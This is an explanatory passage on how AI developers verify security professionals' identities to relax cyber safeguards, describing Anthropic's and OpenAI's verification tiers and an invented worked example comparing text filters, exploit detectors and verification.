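The developer can also verify the user's identity outside the conversation. Anthropic does this for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it is meant to allow | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
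| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest to background checks and strong login security, and provide evidence of its testing work. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and normally keeps users' data to look for misuse.

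OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, follows the same principle. Individuals can verify their identity to get fewer restrictions on security work, and companies can request access for a team.

To see how verification and better detection work together, suppose a text filter flags the same 1,000 exploit requests as the perfect detector, and also 1,000 harmless requests for debugging and patching. A verification programme then exempts 800 of the 900 authorised exploit requests and 200 of the debugging and patching requests. It also mistakenly exempts five criminal requests, perhaps sent from stolen accounts.

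| Safeguard | Authorised exploit work blocked | Other harmless work blocked | Criminal requests blocked | Precision for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Perfect exploit detector | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Text filter with verification | 100 | 800 | 95 | 10% |
| Perfect exploit detector with verification | 100 | 0 | 95 | 49% |

In this invented case, better detection and verification each cut wrong blocks from 1,900 to 900, and together to 100. A perfect detector is much more useful once verification has cleared most authorised testers. However, verification slightly reduces recall, and real numbers could favour either measure.

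Verification answers the objection about authorisation well, but it gives gates no particular advantage over filters, because a developer can combine it with either. A permanent weight edit, though, would require a separate copy of the model for verified users.

It also leaves some errors about who is doing the work. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for the tier meant for exploit development, even for legitimate work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks and says reviews are taking longer, which is too slow for a company that needs to test a patch tonight. Approval also covers a person or team, even though permission to attack a system is specific to a target. If a verified tester attacks a system outside the agreed scope, the model may do the same work as before, and the developer would need something like a list of approved targets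 to notice.
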